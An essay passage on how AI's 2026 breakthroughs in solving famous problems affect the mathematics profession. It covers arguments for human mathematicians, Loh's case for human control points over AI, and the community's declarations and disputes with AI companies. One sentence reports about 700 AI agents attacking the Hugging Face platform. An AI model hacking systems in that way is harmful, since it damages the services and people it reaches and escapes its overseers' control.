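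Kontorovich thinks mathematics would be fine even if all outside research funding disappeared. He expects most people who want to learn deep mathematics to want human teachers, so universities would need experts to teach them. His main evidence is how unpopular remote schooling was during the COVID pandemic. This is a reasonable argument for teaching jobs, but a university could meet that demand with full-time lecturers who have no time for research. Etingof and Gerovitch point out that donors have endowed a noticeable share of posts for academic mathematics, and that universities generally cannot spend this money elsewhere. They don't say how large the share is. These endowments should keep some professors in work, but most graduate students and postdocs depend on teaching budgets and grants that universities and funders have to renew.

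## Reasons for having human mathematicians

Universities and governments need a reason to keep employing and funding mathematicians, and new theorems used to be an easy one to give. Koberda and Kontorovich test the other reasons by assuming that AI alone can solve any problem that people and AI can solve together, though neither believes this is true yet. They also assume that AI explains its work better than any person and is better at choosing what to study next. A reason that still holds under these assumptions doesn't depend on the weaknesses of current models.

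Strogatz asked about the same imagined world in July, in a live discussion at the International Congress that he hosted with the physicist Janna Levin and that Quanta Magazine recorded. The guests were Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, American Mathematical Society president Ravi Vakil, and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University. Strogatz thought it obvious that AI would come to ask interesting questions and to explain mathematics better than the celebrated popular writer Martin Gardner, and he asked whether mathematics would still be fun.

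Vakil saw little value in debating what happens after a "singularity", when AI has far surpassed people. He said anyone who predicts the end of human mathematicians needs some evidence. Venkatesh was willing to imagine such a future. In graduate school he met many people who were much better at mathematics than he was, and he expected never to match them, but he was happy to spend his life on the subject.

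### Doing mathematics for its own sake

Chess is more popular than ever, although computers have been stronger than the best human players for a generation. In 1997 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue by 3½ to 2½. Leykekhman (2026), in *Lessons from Chess*, recounts that Kasparov accused the IBM team of secretly helping the machine, and that people immediately began discussing the death of chess. Ten years later no human could compete with computers. Yet millions of people now play online every day, and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, has 3.7 million followers on YouTube.

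Fast chess games have replaced long, slow ones, and hardly anyone outside India, Uzbekistan and the chess world was following the world championship match in November. Teams of one human and one computer were also briefly popular, but Kontorovich recalls that computers soon became so strong that a team tended to lose whenever the human overruled the computer's first choice.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen explains why people kept playing. De Toffoli and Duede, drawing on a 2019 paper of his, describe his explanation as a difference between the aim of a game and the purpose of playing it. In Twister, a party game in which players tangle themselves up on a mat, the aim is to be the last one standing, but people play to have fun together. A Go player aims to win, yet she can play so well that even a defeat is an achievement. Players have to try to win or there is no real game, but they want something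 else out of it. A chess player could win by secretly copying an engine's moves, but she would miss everything she enjoys about chess.

If mathematics is like this, the aim is to prove the theorem, and the purpose is to struggle with the problem and come to see why the theorem is true. The Fields medalist Cédric Villani made a similar point by comparing mathematics to the television series *Columbo*, according to *AI challenges maths by solving the unsolvable*, an October AFP report in Japan Today. Viewers usually know from the start who the murderer is, and they watch to see how the detective works it out. Villani thinks the path matters more than the conclusion in mathematics too.

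Gambhir uses satire to argue for the same view. He says he looks forward to the day when ChatGPT can enjoy a sunset for him, just as he already saves time on scenic hikes by taking an Uber. He mainly mocks the idea that researchers exist to fill a repository with facts. By that standard, he writes, the most successful research institution in history would be the library Jorge Luis Borges imagined in 1941, which holds every possible book. Its shelves include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but also countless wrong ones, and nobody can tell which are correct.

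Levin's experience suggests that working out an answer can be a pleasure even when it is already known. She once had to work out a black-hole solution of Einstein's equations that others had found long before, and she remembers it as a great moment in her life. Vakil compared discovery to being the first person to come upon a lake on a new island, which can be a joy even if a drone might also have found it.

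The comparison with chess doesn't hold for professional mathematicians, though. People can still play chess against opponents of their own strength after a machine beats them, but once a machine has solved an open problem, no mathematician can be the first to solve it. Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won a Fields Medal in 2022, told the French Mathematical Society this autumn, "All the avenues of research I had are now gone". He could still work through the proofs for pleasure, as Levin did, but he wouldn't be discovering anything new.

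Chess players also had more time to adjust. Mikhail Botvinnik, a former world champion who worked on chess programs, expected them to play at master level by 1975, but was more than a decade too early. Leykekhman says that only a year ago nobody expected AI to come so far in mathematics.

*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for students, argues that machines couldn't take over all of mathematics, just as they couldn't take over all dancing or speaking, because mathematics is a human practice. But it warns that people might find it virtually impossible to become experts at a professional level. Some people will probably always do mathematics because they enjoy it, but that doesn't explain why anybody should pay them.

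### What the public pays for

Chess professionals live mostly on prizes, lessons, sponsors and viewers, whereas taxpayers support mathematicians largely because they expect useful knowledge in return. Leykekhman notes that no number of chess games will provide a foundation for quantum mechanics. Governments spent heavily on mathematics because of the Cold War, and the number of doctorates that American universities awarded in mathematics and statistics grew from 160 in 1949–50 to about 2,000 in 2019–20. If AI can supply the useful knowledge, Leykekhman expects people to ask very soon, "what are pure mathematicians being paid for?" He says there is no support for the traditional answer that if even 1% of pure research turns out to be useful, it pays for the rest.

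In *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Collas (2026) describes human understanding as the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs as its residue. De Toffoli and Duede would agree, which is why they call it an "unnecessary retreat" to treat mathematics as a game and tell mathematicians to keep playing.

The Quanta Magazine panel described this product more concretely. Venkatesh thinks of his research as storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He explores a landscape and wonders how to describe it so that it engages his colleagues. Kontorovich's example of a good mathematical story begins with Euclid's five postulates and the question of whether the fifth, about parallel lines, follows from the other four. Nobody doubted that the fifth was true, but people who pursued this seemingly useless question eventually found consistent geometries in which it fails. Some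 2,000 years after Euclid, Einstein used curved geometry in his theory of gravity. Someone who learned only that the fifth postulate doesn't follow from the others would have missed nearly all of this.

Venkatesh said that mathematics is both a science and a humanity, and that since the Second World War mathematicians have emphasized the scientific side, partly because it is easier to fund. He would like them to embrace the humanistic side. That might be healthier for the subject, but it could also leave fewer paid jobs for mathematicians, because a country can value a subject highly and still pay very few people to work on it. A member of the audience pointed out that many other disciplines can also claim to sharpen minds and enrich lives. Some of them are already under pressure. Koberda recalls that the University of Chicago considered replacing much of its foreign-language teaching with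 ChatGPT, although it seems not to have done so.

### Loh's argument from control

Some economists thought mathematicians should adapt and give up control. One of them, Joshua Gans, described the crisis as "a loss of control from incumbents in a scientific field". Partly in response to these economists, Po-Shen Loh of Carnegie Mellon University offers a more practical reason.

1. People should help humanity flourish. Loh takes this as an axiom and wants every profession to adopt it publicly.
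2. No species has ever handed control of its own future to a far less capable one. People therefore can't expect to stay in charge of highly capable AI unless they insist on it.
3. Programmers wrote the instructions that older software follows, but nobody can read the tangle of artificial neurons in a modern AI model. AI agents have also begun to hack, as when about 700 of them attacked the platform Hugging Face in July. Every point where AI could do serious harm, from banking to drinking water, therefore needs a human expert in charge.
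4. According to Actu Alt Plus' *Maths face à l’IA* (2026), Loh thinks it doesn't help to let another AI do the supervising, because the problem is one of trust.
5. As AI spreads, these control points will multiply until there are far more skilled jobs than people to fill them.
6. Control points without a competent person will fail. AI companies will then have to slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee AI, either by choice or because disasters force them to.

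Loh compares this to driving, where a car can go faster than its driver can run but shouldn't go faster than the driver can steer.

The observation about species is weak evidence because humans are the only species so far ahead of all the others, and we can't infer much from one case about machines that people design and train. Loh himself quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who knows of one good example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby and its mother. But the argument holds without the observation about species, because the attack on Hugging Face is reason enough to want competent people watching.

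Loh's argument about trust is harder to apply to pure mathematics. Lean's checking program is conventional software whose code people can read, so mathematicians who relied on it for the Riemann proof weren't trusting one AI to supervise another. No comparable program can certify that an AI system's decision in a bank or a waterworks is safe. The argument is therefore a stronger case for having mathematically trained people in other industries than for having people do research in number theory.

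It also doesn't follow that companies will create all these jobs. Suppose an AI system at a water company makes 1,000 adjustments a day and an engineer can properly check 50. The company needs 20 engineers to check every adjustment, but only one to check a random 5%. How many it hires will depend on its budget, its insurers and the law. Loh allows for this, since he expects that it may take disasters to make the companies slow down. His "tsunami of skilled jobs" is a forecast of how many people would be needed for safety, which may be far more than companies hire.

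Loh concedes that, without his axiom, mathematics doesn't need people if AI does everything better. With the axiom, he thinks people who care about humanity must steer research, which requires a community of mathematicians. Gans could fairly reply that professionals have an interest in believing this.

### People who can judge what machines produce

Others argue for human judgment without predicting a shortage of workers. Koberda thinks people must understand important fields well enough to evaluate what machines do in them, which he calls epistemic self-governance. Mark Braverman, a theoretical computer scientist at Princeton, argues similarly in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026) that nobody can govern a world where machines do most of the thinking if everyone defers to them blindly. He sees mathematically trained people throughout government, industry and daily life as a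 form of "defense in depth".

A health official might ask an AI model how accurate a screening test is. The model replies, correctly, that the test detects every case of the disease and wrongly flags only 1% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, testing 1,000 people produces one true alarm and about ten false ones, so somebody who tests positive has only about a 9% chance of being ill. An official who doesn't know to ask how likely a positive result is to be right may order a risky treatment for everyone who tests positive.

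A better model would probably warn her. She could also ask models from several companies, and their agreement would be some evidence, although models that learned from the same texts may share errors. But she needs some understanding of her own to know when to ask for a second opinion and what to do if the answers differ. A good introductory probability course would teach her enough for this case. The example supports teaching mathematics to many people and employing a smaller number who know it well enough to train the teachers and examine harder cases.

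Etingof and Gerovitch give the most complete account of why society will need mathematicians. They identify four functions of mathematics and expect people to play a part in each.

| Function | Why people would be needed | The reply if AI does everything better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Discover fundamental truths | To formulate questions and decide which come first | AI may do this better too, as Etingof and Gerovitch accept |
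| Form part of human culture | To interpret mathematics and communicate it | AI could explain it to the public directly |
| Provide tools for applications | To apply mathematics in many more areas, including AI safety | AI could do most of the applying |
| Develop people's minds | To teach, because people are social | Schools need teachers, who don't have to be researchers |

They answer the first reply by arguing that mathematics exists to expand human knowledge, so a discovery isn't complete until people understand it. They call the cultural function "irreducibly human", and would accept mathematicians taking a secondary role in discovery as long as mathematicians interpret the results.

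*Are we heading for a future of superintelligent AI mathematicians?* (Harris, 2025) reports that Yang-Hui He, a mathematical physicist at the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, marveled at how well AI did mathematics without understanding it, and then asked, "Where is our place?" But he wanted to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so badly that he was willing for mathematicians to "become priests to oracles" to get one. The Navier-Stokes proof came 14 months later in a form that few people can read, so mathematicians have plenty of work to do interpreting it.

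But a priest who can't question the oracle just repeats it, and his congregation might as well consult it themselves. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) raises the possibility that AI will far exceed human expositors and take the lead in mathematical understanding. People would then need human interpreters only if they had reason to want an independent judgment. Koberda's argument helps Etingof and Gerovitch here, because a person who learned the subject by her own effort can sometimes tell when a fluent explanation is wrong.

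In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Koberda grants that curation, judgment and even intellectual agency may not stay uniquely human, but he wants people to keep these abilities whether or not machines have them. His position is easier to sustain than one that relies on people keeping an advantage over machines, but he then has to show that the abilities are worth years of training.

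### Mathematics as training in clear thinking

The mathematician Stéphane Mallat, who received the 2025 gold medal of France's national research center (CNRS), mainly emphasizes what mathematics does for the people who learn it. He told AFP that mathematics goes far beyond calculation and is "a way of thinking clearly". His short book on the mathematics behind AI ends with a plea for teaching and suggests long projects for secondary-school classes, according to Littéramath's review, *Mathématiques de l’intelligence pas si artificielle* (2026).

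Kontorovich turns this idea into an argument for keeping experts. He expects students to want human teachers, and adds that people who can think deeply have richer lives and that studying pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to do this. If all this is true, individual students' choices will sustain the demand for human experts however good AI becomes, and he doesn't need to persuade governments of anything.

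His evidence for the benefits of pure mathematics includes Abraham Lincoln, who decided that he could never be a lawyer without knowing what "demonstrate" means, so he went home to his father's house and studied Euclid until he could prove any proposition in the first six books. The story doesn't show how much Euclid helped him, because a man who would do that to understand one word was probably a careful thinker already. The success of mathematics graduates in other careers is weak evidence for the same reason.

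There is better evidence that students can't get the training without doing the work. Kontorovich told the Quanta Magazine audience that test scores now have two peaks. Students who use AI to get past a confusing point learn faster and do well, while those who have it do their homework fail. This doesn't show that learning mathematics makes students think more clearly about anything else.

Koberda has two other objections. If AI already knows every path through the subject, people might find a less unpleasant way to train their minds. And AI might become so good at conversation that students feel better understood by it than by nearly anyone they know. Kontorovich still expects most people to prefer human company because it is in their nature. Etingof and Gerovitch can at least point to experience, since excellent lectures have been free online for years and students still go to classes.

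Strogatz dislikes justifying mathematics by the skills it builds. To him, telling people to study geometry because it teaches logic and patience is like telling them to play soccer to exercise their legs. He wants to do mathematics because it is beautiful and makes him happier. Vakil doesn't see why people should have to choose between these reasons, since American children play soccer for fun and also become healthier.

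Vakil also sees practical value in the training. He said mathematics is one of the biggest majors at Stanford because students want habits of mind for careers that may not exist yet, not because they all plan to get doctorates. Mallat told AFP that mathematicians are luckier than the farm workers whom tractors displaced, because someone who knows mathematics can do "an enormous number of things". But if AI becomes better than people at most intellectual work, mathematicians will face competition from it in those other jobs too.

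Training in clear thinking is a strong reason to employ many people, because schools and universities teach mathematics to millions. But most of those employed would be teachers, just as a town that wants to encourage exercise needs coaches more than Olympic athletes. Leykekhman suggests that education could, and perhaps should, play a larger role as the role of research diminishes.

### Choosing what is worth knowing

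Braverman thinks deciding which mathematics matters will be the last task left to people. He grants that AI can help them explore and evaluate the options, but says a machine "cannot decide what matters to *us*". When critics accuse mathematicians of moving the goalposts after each AI success, he answers that moving them is part of the job. Nobody would accuse appraisers of cheating if they marked down gold after somebody invented alchemy, and mathematicians should likewise revise what they think a proof is worth now that proofs are easier to produce.

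Braverman's claim differs from Ken Ono's, which is that AI can't generate good questions. A pollster might learn to predict every voter's choice perfectly, but the country would still hold an election because the voters are entitled to decide. Similarly, AI might predict which theorems mathematicians will love and still have no authority to choose for them. No improvement in AI would refute Braverman's claim, because it concerns the right to decide rather than skill at deciding.

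Kontorovich similarly argued at the congress that even if AI asks its own questions, someone has told it to, and someone is paying the electricity bill for a reason. But at the moment, that bill is usually paid by an AI company. Braverman's "us" could mean mathematicians, the companies, the taxpayers or everyone, and each group might choose differently. His argument shows that people should decide what is worth knowing, but it doesn't show that those people should be professional mathematicians.

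Human mathematicians are well qualified to judge new mathematics because it is difficult to judge what one doesn't understand. Vakil described hearing about a new theorem with someone from another country and a completely different school system, and both of them nodding because they knew it was amazing. Kontorovich added that he had dismissed some results as uninteresting until he learned more and realized they were breakthroughs. People who knew less mathematics would have had no chance to change their minds.

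Timothy Gowers imagines a job that would use this kind of judgment. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes his idea that a mathematician might select from "a vast sea of AI-generated mathematics" and write a book about it. Readers may value the book because it reflects a particular person's interests, even if a machine could write a better one. But a large supply of AI-generated mathematics doesn't create a need for many such curators if each has few readers. Gowers also fears that mathematical culture may be destroyed, leaving the mathematics with no community of human experts.

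The companies may also lose interest. IBM dismantled Deep Blue after the Kasparov match, and Leykekhman expects technology firms to leave mathematics alone very soon. Kontorovich and Strogatz predict the same, which would leave mathematicians with the subject to themselves and a powerful new tool. *Mathematics in the age of the reproduction of intelligence* (2026) more gloomily forecasts that market forces will take over pure mathematics and begin a "neo-Babylonian era", in which the subject is again inseparable from its uses. Both forecasts could come true if the companies stop chasing famous problems but keep funding profitable mathematics.

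François Charles, who heads the mathematics department at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, is concerned about how people will enter the profession but "not at all pessimistic" about the science. He told AFP that AI may remove some obstacles and that scientists need to be more ambitious. He is right if AI remains a tool that people direct towards larger goals. But if Koberda and Kontorovich's assumption holds, AI would reach the more ambitious goals first too.

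Yang-Hui He says AI "strangely makes mathematics more human" by getting people to talk to one another again. As he explains to Bischoff in *Can AI make mathematics more human?*, a number theorist and an expert on differential equations often can't understand each other's work, but they find common ground once they start talking about data and patterns. He has spent eight years going from field to field, asking mathematicians whether they have data that might hide a structure. For AI to help in this way, there must be enough mathematicians to have these conversations, but they don't have to be better than machines at anything.

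### How many mathematicians would be enough

None of these reasons establishes how many human mathematicians are needed. According to Koberda and Kontorovich, Etingof and Gerovitch describe human mathematicians as an "intellectual reserve", but a country could keep a reserve of a few hundred. Koberda replies that great mathematicians depend on a vast network of other people who teach, criticize and reorganize ideas. Braverman likewise thinks that a community's judgment is credible only when plenty of its members are actively doing the work. Both claims are plausible, but nobody knows whether a network half the present size would work half as well, nearly as well or not at all.

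Erring on the side of funding too many mathematicians would cost little. Braverman estimates that American universities have roughly 8,000 research mathematicians. If each cost $200,000 a year, the total would be $1.6 billion, or about $5 per American. A government that saw even a modest chance of needing them later could reasonably pay that as insurance, particularly since new ones take so long to train.

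However, even inexpensive fields can face cuts. Vakil told the congress that his first worry was AI's use as "a Trojan horse for anti-intellectualism". He said that some people were already citing AI as a reason to reduce research funding and graduate places, and that their reasons made no sense. By November, Dartmouth College had stopped taking applications to its mathematics graduate program for 2027–28.

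## What mathematicians have asked for and what has been done

Mathematicians have little say over university budgets and even less over what AI companies do. In 2026 they tried to gain influence through declarations, open letters and an advisory group. None of these is binding, so they work only if companies want mathematicians' goodwill or mathematicians change their own behavior.

### The Leiden Declaration

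A working group of 16 people published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026, three months before the Navier–Stokes announcement. The group began work after a September 2025 conference at Leiden University of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. It thinks AI threatens five things that mathematicians value: proofs that are both certain and illuminating, credit for identifiable authors, arguments that people can check without proprietary equipment, fair evaluation, and the freedom to choose what to study.

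The group addresses most of its requests to mathematicians. It asks them to disclose the AI tools they use, take full responsibility for errors and missing citations, and never credit an AI system as an author. It also asks them to consider whether a smaller or non-proprietary tool would do, even if it takes longer. The group wants mathematical societies to insist on peer review, protect authors whose papers companies might use as training data without consent, and support laboratories that do not depend on industry. It wants governments to regulate the AI industry and pay for public computing.

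The group asks much less of the companies. It asks them to meet the standards mathematicians expect of one another when they work with mathematicians, and to let employees speak openly about company policy. The group acknowledges that mathematicians have a recognized voice in universities and public policy but "no comparable role in the corporate decision-making" that now affects their field.

The International Mathematical Union (IMU), which organizes the field's main congress, endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The declaration's *Signatories* page later listed 4,487 signatories. Societies and journals could enforce the recommendations by making them conditions of publication. They have reason to, because editors are receiving more AI proofs than they can vet. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the IMU's publishing committee, told Scientific American that AI can be very useful but that its benefits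 are getting small compared with "the huge mess around it".

The Leiden group also explains that companies care so much about mathematics because automatic proof checking gives them a practically unlimited supply of training problems. The companies hope that a model trained this way will get better at reasoning in general.

### The Fields medalists' argument

The first collective response to the Navier–Stokes proof was friendly. In its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), dated 10 September, the European Mathematical Society joined in "admiration and celebration" of the result. It pointed out that the proof followed a strategy close to that of Diego Córdoba, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng. The society also said that OpenAI's exclusive access to the model was a major problem, but left this for mathematicians to deal with and asked nothing of the company.

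The next day, 25 Fields Medalists published a much sharper declaration, which Tao posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). The signatories include Tao, Pierre Deligne, Peter Scholze and Maryna Viazovska. AI researchers use "misalignment" to mean a difference between what a model pursues and what people want from it, but the medalists use it to mean a difference between AI companies and mathematicians.

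In their account, companies want to solve famous problems because each one is a benchmark, a public test of what a model can do. In *As mathematicians grapple with AI, divisions are multiplying* (Allison, 2026), the mathematician Joshua Grochow describes the sales pitch as the claim that a company that has "solved" the hardest intellectual subject can supposedly solve everything else. For this purpose, being first matters far more than whether anyone can use the proof.

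According to the medalists, mathematicians want to understand the basic structures of shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. The medalists, like Tao in his August essay, regard famous problems as a measure of that understanding, because solving one used to take new ideas that others could learn from. Supervisors likewise often give students problems to develop their skills.

The two aims diverge when a machine produces an answer without developing such ideas, as Tao had already warned. The company can then announce its result, but mathematicians still have most of their work to do. The medalists complain that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly. They write that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" unless willing mathematicians do this afterward. They fear that ever faster production of "true/false" statements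 could destroy fertile ground.

They exaggerate a little when they say that solving a famous problem used to be "a certain sign of new insights." Many mathematicians learned less than they had hoped from the 1976 computer proof of the four-color theorem. Such cases were rare enough to be notorious, but AI could make them common.

The medalists say AI could enhance and accelerate real mathematical study, and they do not want to get rid of it. They ask only that mathematicians, companies and society address these issues "urgently", and they name no step that a company should take. The lack of specific steps probably made the declaration easier to sign, and nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed it by 22 September. It also made it easy for a company to say that it was responding.

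Tao's signature drew particular attention because he had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett quotes a blog comment in which Tao looks back on "that infamous advertisement" and says companies are racing to build powerful autonomous AI "regardless of their actual value to society". The same week, other mathematicians launched the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), which they had been planning before the Navier–Stokes news.

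### The letter to the Royal Society

Luckhurst reports that 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, sent a letter asking its president, Paul Nurse, to declare an AI "emergency". They were extremely concerned about the implications of AI for humanity and civilization, after AI executives had warned of a 10% chance of human extinction within a decade. Another 500 mathematicians endorsed the letter.

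On 29 October the society held a conference, "Mathematics in the Age of AI". About 300 people filled its London headquarters and at least 700 took part online. Ben Green, who convened the meeting with his Oxford colleague Jon Keating, opened it by saying that there could be a golden age of mathematics but that "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*). The program also included technical discussion of recent number theory. Luckhurst doubts that the signatories had a conference in mind. It addressed mathematicians' worries about their field but did little to answer a letter about the survival of civilization.

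### Why researchers may stop sharing ideas

Mathematicians usually talk about their work long before they finish it. They can do this because rivals have been slow and fairly considerate. Caltech mathematicians protesting a planned AI competition write in the *Open Letter about the Mathathon* (2026) that their colleagues take care "not to scoop other mathematicians at the last mile".

AI companies are much faster, and they have a commercial reason to be first. 华尔街见闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* (roughly, "25 Fields medalists protest, OpenAI withdraws sponsorship") warns that a leading laboratory can learn of a promising direction, spend tens of millions of dollars on language models, and finish the proof before the person who found the direction.

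Suppose a researcher has a 30% chance of completing a proof by herself, and a 50% chance if she gives talks about her approach and gets advice. Let q be the chance that a company hears about the talks and finishes first. If she gives them, her chance of being the one to prove the theorem is

0.5 × (1 − q),

which is more than 30% only if q is below 40%. When a rival would have needed years to catch up, q was small and talking was the sensible choice. OpenAI's agents needed about 88 hours for Navier–Stokes. If q is 60%, talking lowers her chance to 20%, and she will do better to keep quiet.

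A company could reply that her talks still make a proof more likely. With q at 60%, the chance that somebody proves the theorem is 80% if she talks and 30% if she doesn't. But this advantage disappears when researchers react by keeping quiet, and so do the conversations in which others would have learned the approach and found their own uses for it. If companies credibly promised to leave alone any unpublished work they hear about, q would fall.

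Keeping quiet about her ideas may not protect a mathematician if she also types them into a commercial model, as Buckmaster and Alpöge did with OpenAI's Codex. The evidence that mathematicians are sharing less is only anecdotal so far, but they have a clear incentive to do so.

### Failed attempts and the route to a result

Tao has repeatedly asked companies to be open about how they get their results. Baker, in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, quotes Tao's warning that solving a problem purely with AI, "particularly without full transparency into the solution process", can leave mathematics worse off. Tao has also complained that companies do not disclose their failures.

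Failures matter partly because nobody can judge a list of successes without them. In October, OpenAI reported results on 372 problems. That would be a success rate of 93% if its model had tried 400 problems and less than 1% if it had tried 40,000. OpenAI disclosed that the model had tried about 4,000, but not which ones it had failed on.

An account of the process would also be useful, because a finished proof contains only the steps that worked. If the agents had tried a natural approach for two days and it always failed at the same inequality, a person who knew this could avoid that approach or try to repair the inequality.

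Publishing everything would not be enough. The Navier–Stokes agents' 130 billion tokens are very roughly 100 billion words, which would take a person more than 700 years to read without a break. People would need either a short summary of the main dead ends or an AI model to search the full record. Companies also have a reason to keep full records private, since competitors might train their own models on them. They would lose far less by publishing a list of the problems they attempted and a few pages on what failed.

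### The advisory group and the October release

OpenAI replied to its critics on 21 September in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. It announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had solved more than 100 other long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's own mathematicians. The company also said it would work with outside advisers on how to review and communicate such results.

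OpenAI first approached a few mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. They are unpaid and offer advice to any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics, but they have no decision-making power at these companies. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (roughly, "OpenAI creates an advisory group on mathematics") that OpenAI excluded the pace of the company's internal progress from the subjects on which the group would advise it.

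Martin Hairer is the only AGMAI member among the 25 original signatories of the medalists' declaration. In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that mathematicians could hardly complain about how companies publish if they refused to say how to do it better. He also thought a refusal would let OpenAI portray them as "out of touch luddites". Jérôme Buzzi replied below the post that companies could easily have hired academics to teach them academic standards if they had been at all interested. Buzzi may be right about the companies' motives, but if a company publicly ignores advice, critics can at least cite the specific advice it ignored.

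AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about the planned release, received more than 600 replies, and published its advice on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). The advice opens with a request that laboratories stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest is for companies that continue anyway, and it starts from the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. Matteo Capucci, a mathematician who liked the advice, singled out a later remark that companies would help more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models (Capucci (2026)).

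A week later OpenAI released its 722 papers. AHM's *Statements* (2026) accused the company of ignoring the advisory group's central request, called the release "a demonstration of power", and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. The accusation is only partly fair. OpenAI had reported more than 100 of its solutions before the group gave any advice, so the release alone does not show that the company kept testing afterward. But the company did not stop, since it announced its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis later in October.

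The release also fell short of the norm that authors verify their own work. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) (roughly, "$15 million! OpenAI and Anthropic ask mathematicians to mark AI's exam papers") reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers and revised 14 others the next day. One was withdrawn over a sign error: under the paper's own conventions a quantity should have been −1, but the model calculated with +1. With the correct sign, a count that had to be zero was not, so the theorem the proof relied on did not apply. The other two withdrawn papers used the same construction. Lean would have rejected such a step, but only about 42% of the main results came with Lean material.

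### The $15 million program

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a program to help mathematicians cope with the rise of AI. The foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic together committed $15 million in funding and resources, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI is giving $5 million plus models and computing power. Anthropic is giving $5 million in money, computing and access to Claude. The foundation administers the grants, which will pay for workshops, conferences and other work on checking, understanding and extending AI results.

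Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents OpenAI's share as an answer to its critics. The sum is modest for a company that spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes proof alone, but it is a lot for mathematicians. At $200,000 a year per mathematician, $15 million would pay for 75 years of work, about five times what it would take to referee the whole October release. In practice it will pay for less checking than that, because some of the money will go to computing and workshops rather than salaries.

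The program therefore partly addresses the complaint that mathematicians check AI proofs without pay. It does less to meet the Leiden group's wish for laboratories financially independent of industry, although it helps that a foundation distributes the money. Separately, the Simons Foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) invited applications until 1 December, so institutes are unlikely to receive that money before 2027.

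### The Mathathon

The one dispute that ended in agreement began with a few Caltech undergraduates. According to Quanta Magazine, Caiman Moreno-Earle, a 19-year-old student, suggested in August that they lock themselves in a basement with AI for 40 hours and try to solve open problems. They asked Anthropic for $1 million in computing credits, expecting perhaps $50,000, and got the full amount. OpenAI matched it. Caltech (2026) then advertised a "Mathathon" for 100 teams under the slogan "40 hours, $1M+ AI credits, solve an open problem." Teams would have to defend their results before leading mathematicians.

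Tasmin Chu, a Caltech graduate student, drafted the open letter against the event. She and the other signatories argued that participants would produce AI mathematics in a weekend and leave the community to spend weeks or months verifying it without pay or credit. They also expected AI companies to take credit for the work of talented undergraduates. They called on the organizers to suspend the event.

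OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of the Caltech "Mathathon" on 10 September. McKay (2026) notes in *OpenAI Is Beefing With Mathematicians, Will No Longer Sponsor Caltech 'Mathathon'* that the company calls AI's effects on mathematics "disruptive", while its critics call them "destructive". OpenAI's research lead Dan Roberts added that the company wanted more contact with mathematicians. Anthropic and the organizers agreed to part ways soon afterward.

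Tao and Sergei Gukov, a Caltech professor, got the two sides talking. Mayla Ward, a graduate student who had signed the letter, suggested looking for new proofs of old results. The organizers accepted, and a nonprofit that Tao leads and the trading firm XTX Markets took over support. Both sides announced the new rules in late September. Teams still work for 40 hours, but some then spend two months revising and writing up their results with mentors.

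Brian Zhao, one of the organizers, has been collecting old proofs that are long and hard to understand. One is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, which means roughly that it can be built up from very simple groups. The proof is more than 250 pages long and fills an entire 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. Mathematicians finished a computer-checked version in 2012, so they don't need a new proof to be certain of the result, but a shorter one could help them understand it much better. Because the theorem is already proved, the teams also don't have to worry about someone else proving it first.

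The organizers moved the event to mid-November, so the mentored write-ups will not be ready before January. The agreement was possible because students controlled the event and had no product to sell. "Everybody involved wants to move mathematics forward," Tao told Quanta Magazine, though AI companies also have other aims.

### Those who would rather adapt

According to Zhao, about 2,000 mathematicians signed the letter against the Mathathon, and about 2,000 people applied to participate or judge. The signatories of the declarations do not speak for everybody.

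Matt Baker of the Georgia Institute of Technology thinks debating whether AI is good or bad for mathematics misses the point, because the world is not going back. He uses AI to prove and formalize theorems, write software, prepare his teaching and understand ideas that interest him. He expects AI will soon be at least as creative as the best human mathematicians. He thinks mathematicians should work out what they need to protect and how to adapt, and he expects them to return to the more humanistic side of the subject and to value teaching and exposition more.

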